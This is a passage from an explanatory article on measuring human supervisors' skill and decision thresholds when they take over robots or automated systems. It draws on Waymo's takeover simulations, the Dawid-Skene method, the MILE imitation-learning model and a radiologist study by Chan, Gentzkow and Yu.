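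The formula also assumes that H and F were the same during the test as in the log. If the supervisor was a little more careful during the test and F fell by two percentage points, the corrected failure rate would be wrong by more than half its value.

### Replaying what the takeover prevented

Missed failures often become apparent without a simulation. If developers can also use a simulation to determine which takeovers were needed, they know all four outcomes and can calculate the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F directly.

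Waymo reported on 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. After each takeover, it ran the same software on the recorded sensor data to simulate where the car would have gone without the operator. It then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. If so, it ran a second simulation in which the other road user could react. For example, an operator might take over to stop the car slowing for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. In the first simulation, the car slows down and the vehicle behind may drive into it because that vehicle repeats its recorded movements, but a real driver would have braked.

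More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so nearly all were needless by the outcome standard. However, Waymo counts every switch to manual driving, and only a tiny fraction had to do with safety. The totals, which include 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, were 29 simulated contacts and 18 real ones.

To calculate a meaningful hit rate from these figures, the analyst must first decide which contacts an operator could have avoided. A rate of 62% (29 of 47) counts every real contact as a miss, but at least one happened in a car without an operator. In eight others, another vehicle ran into the stationary car, which a takeover could hardly have prevented.

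Small errors in the simulator also matter more when failures are very rare. In the running example, a simulator that wrongly sorted 5% of takeovers would still give an H of 86% and an F of 15%, close to the truth. In the Phoenix data, a simulator that wrongly predicted a contact after one sound takeover in 1,000 would produce at least as many false contacts as the total number of contacts reported. Waymo calls its simulations "informative, but not definitive". Each simulated road user has one fixed response to a given situation, but real people's reaction times vary enough to affect whether a collision happens.

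### Several people judging the same cases

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who assessed the same patients and sometimes disagreed. The method applies to supervisors if several of them judge the same automated decisions.

The failure rate and each supervisor's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) can be estimated from how often three supervisors agree. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and the shares of those patterns give seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns. Two supervisors give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

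The calculation starts with a guess about which cases were failures, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each person's H and F, then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each case was a failure. These probabilities replace the guess, and the two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

Suppose three supervisors with d' = 2 and k = 1 independently judge 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are failures.

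| Supervisors who would take over | Decisions | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | 89% |
| Two | 77 | 22% |
| One | 323 | 1% |
| None | 566 | less than 0.1% |

A majority vote would label 111 decisions as failures, but more than half of them would be sound. The Dawid and Skene method avoids this because it also estimates how rare failures are. When two of three votes are for failure, it estimates only a 22% probability that the decision was a failure.

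The method assumes that supervisors' answers are independent of one another once we know whether a case is a failure. This assumption often fails when supervisors watch the same screen. Suppose that in 5% of sound cases, a shiny tray makes the robot appear to have lost its grip, and all three supervisors would take over every time. Their agreement on these cases would lead the method to overestimate their accuracy.

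| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 9.4% |
| H | 84% | 94% |
| F | 20% | 16% |
| d' | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The three supervisors' answers would not reveal the mistake, because the estimates fit the pattern of answers perfectly. Adding a sensor on the robot's gripper, or a supervisor with a different view of the robot, would help more than adding another person at the same screen.

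Only one person can take over a robot at a time, so other supervisors have to say what they would have done or judge a recording. They face none of the consequences of acting, so their criterion may differ from the one they use when in control. Their sensitivity should change less, provided the recording shows what the supervisor in control saw.

### Changing the payoffs or the failure rate

An experimenter can also vary the supervisor's payoffs and measure how the takeover rate changes. If each condition includes planted failures and planted sound cases, each payoff gives a separate point on the supervisor's ROC curve, and the experimenter can use these points to check whether the two distributions have equal spreads. The overall takeover rate alone doesn't solve the identification problem, because each new payoff adds one rate but also one criterion to estimate.

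The points may be hard to tell apart, because people respond weakly to payoffs. If the penalty for a missed failure rises from 19 to 100, as in the earlier example, a supervisor who shifts the criterion only a third of the optimal distance will go from catching 42 of 50 planted failures to catching 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger penalties might separate the points more, but sensitivity was also lower in Lacson and colleagues' penalty group, and a curve can't be traced from points that lie on different curves.

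Changing the failure rate looks more promising, because the takeover rate, q = F + (H − F)p, is a linear function of the failure rate p. If the developers make the robot fail in 20% of decisions instead of 5%, and the supervisor doesn't change their criterion, the takeover rate will rise from 19.3% to 29.5%. The slope, H − F, is then 0.68, and extending the line to a failure rate of zero gives F = 16%. Developers could recover H and F this way without identifying individual failures, as long as they know the two failure rates.

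But a sensible supervisor will shift their criterion when the failure rate changes. With the best criterion for a 20% failure rate, they would take over in 52% of decisions, and the slope would be 2.2. H − F can't be more than 1, so the developers would at least know that something was wrong. If the supervisor shifted their criterion only slightly, the slope could be believable but wrong. The change in failure rate therefore has to be brief and unannounced, so that the supervisor has little time to adapt, but a brief test contains few failures.

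### Modelling the supervisor while training the robot

All of these approaches require extra data. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, instead adds assumptions about how people decide to take over. It fits a model of the supervisor to the same log it uses to train the robot.

In simplified form, the takeover model described earlier is

takeover probability = Φ((A − c) / σ)

A is the advantage of the person's own action over the one they expect from the robot, c is the effort of taking over, and σ is the spread of the random variation in the person's decisions. The full model averages this probability over the actions the person might take. Statisticians call a model of this form a probit model.

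MILE trains two neural networks. The first is the robot's new policy, which also serves as a model of how the person acts. The second, called the "mental model", estimates what the person expects the robot to do.

To calculate A without a score for each action, MILE assumes that people choose better actions more often, so that the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities under the person's policy. Training gives equal weight to predicting when the person takes over, which adjusts both networks, and predicting what they do afterwards, which adjusts only the policy.

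The terms correspond to those of signal detection theory as follows.

| Signal detection theory | MILE | How MILE obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence of failure in a given situation | A / σ | A from the two networks, σ set by hand |
| Criterion k | c / σ | Set by hand |
| Sensitivity d' | The gap in average A between failing and sound cases, divided by σ | The gap from the two networks, σ set by hand |

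MILE doesn't estimate the supervisor's criterion. Korkmaz and Bıyık instead chose c and σ separately for each task, partly because the calculated advantages had very different scales. For a simulated lunar lander, c was 3 and σ was 1, so k was 3. For robot-arm tasks, k ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. If a person expects the robot to do exactly as well as they would, A is around zero, and the model gives a takeover probability of about 0.1% for the lander and between 21% and 33% for the arms.

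A wrong value of c can change what the robot learns. In the experiment with a real robot arm, c was 70 and σ was 100. Suppose the operator actually found taking over harder, so that the right c was 120, and took over 24% of the time in some situation. Their real advantage over the robot would be 50. With c set to 70, the estimated advantage would be zero, which would mean the operator expected the robot to do as well as they could. The model would therefore treat reluctance to take over as approval of the robot's behaviour. Simpler methods have the same problem when they count every case of restraint as a sign of good behaviour.

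In four simulated tasks with 15 training episodes, MILE did best or tied for best against five other methods, including HG-DAgger and RLIF. In a longer test on two of the tasks, it took at most 10 rounds to match the expert that supplied the corrections, and then surpassed it. However, the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, so these tests don't show how well MILE performs when the formula is wrong.

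Tests with people provide better evidence. In one, a person supervised a real robot arm putting an eight-sided block through a matching hole. With MILE, the robot reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation-learning methods compared with MILE barely improved. In a separate study, 10 people took over about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than both a rule that never predicted a takeover and an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds.

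Different combinations of c and A can give the same takeover probability, so the model can predict takeovers well without separating the supervisor's criterion from their view of the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, although people sometimes wait to see what a robot will do, and that it assumes people have an accurate idea of the robot's policy. Developers could test the choice of c by making takeovers slightly harder for a while, such as by requiring a second button press. If the model is right, a larger c alone should explain the change in takeovers.

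### Separating skill from threshold in field data

Economists have faced the same problem with doctors and judges, who often make very different decisions about similar cases. Researchers used to explain the differences mainly by preferences, assuming for example that a strict judge simply has a lower threshold for detaining people. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu allow skill to vary as well, in a study of how radiologists in the US veterans' health system diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays.

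Chan and colleagues' method relies on two conditions that a takeover log often doesn't meet. First, at a given place and time, the hospitals assigned patients to radiologists more or less at random, so every radiologist faced about the same true rate of pneumonia. Second, missed cases were often discovered, because patients who went home with untreated pneumonia tended to return within days and receive a diagnosis. The researchers could therefore estimate each radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate, though they couldn't see which diagnoses were wrong.

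If all radiologists were equally skilled, they would lie on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis could prevent at most one miss, so a graph of misses against diagnoses, both as shares of all patients, would have a slope between −1 and 0. Chan and colleagues found a positive slope, meaning that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. Differences in threshold alone therefore can't explain their decisions.

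The payoff formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two supervisors watch a robot that fails in 5% of decisions, and both consider a missed failure 19 times as bad as a needless takeover.

| | d' = 2 | d' = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best beta | 1 | 1 |
| Takeovers | 19% of decisions | 33% of decisions |
| Missed failures | 0.8% of decisions | 1.5% of decisions |

The less skilled supervisor takes over more often and still misses nearly twice as many failures. An owner who saw only the takeover rates might blame nervousness and tell this supervisor to take over less often, which would cause even more misses. Chan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about radiologists. They estimated that differences in skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates, and that training would do more good than imposing a uniform threshold.

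Developers can use the same idea if they assign supervisors to shifts at random and can see every missed failure. Let m be the share of all decisions that are missed failures. For each supervisor,

H = 1 − m / p

F = (q − p + m) / (1 − p)

The only unknown is p, which is the same for all supervisors. It must be at least as large as any supervisor's m and can't exceed any supervisor's q + m, because every failure leads to either a takeover or a visible miss. In the running example, the first supervisor's records alone place p between 0.8% and 20%. Adding the second supervisor, with k = 2, narrows the range to 2.5%–7.2%. The first supervisor's d' must then be between 1.4 and 2.3. A strict supervisor narrows the range most because their takeovers hide few failures.

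To get exact estimates instead of ranges, Chan and colleagues assumed that the radiologists' evidence followed normal distributions and that each radiologist chose the best threshold for their own skill and preferences. The threshold assumption let them infer that a missed case mattered to radiologists about seven times as much as a false positive. This estimate is less certain than the finding about skill, because the true ratio could be quite different if radiologists shift their criterion too little, as people do in payoff experiments, or misjudge how common pneumonia is. The positive slope doesn't depend on the threshold assumption, but it does depend on random assignment and on misses coming to light equally often for every radiologist.

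Differences in skill also cause problems for studies of judges. To estimate how detention before trial affects people, researchers often compare defendants who happened to get a strict judge with those who got a lenient one. This method usually assumes that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge would, and some others as well. If the strict judge is also worse at recognising risk, they will release some people whom the lenient judge would have detained, and the comparison can be badly misleading.
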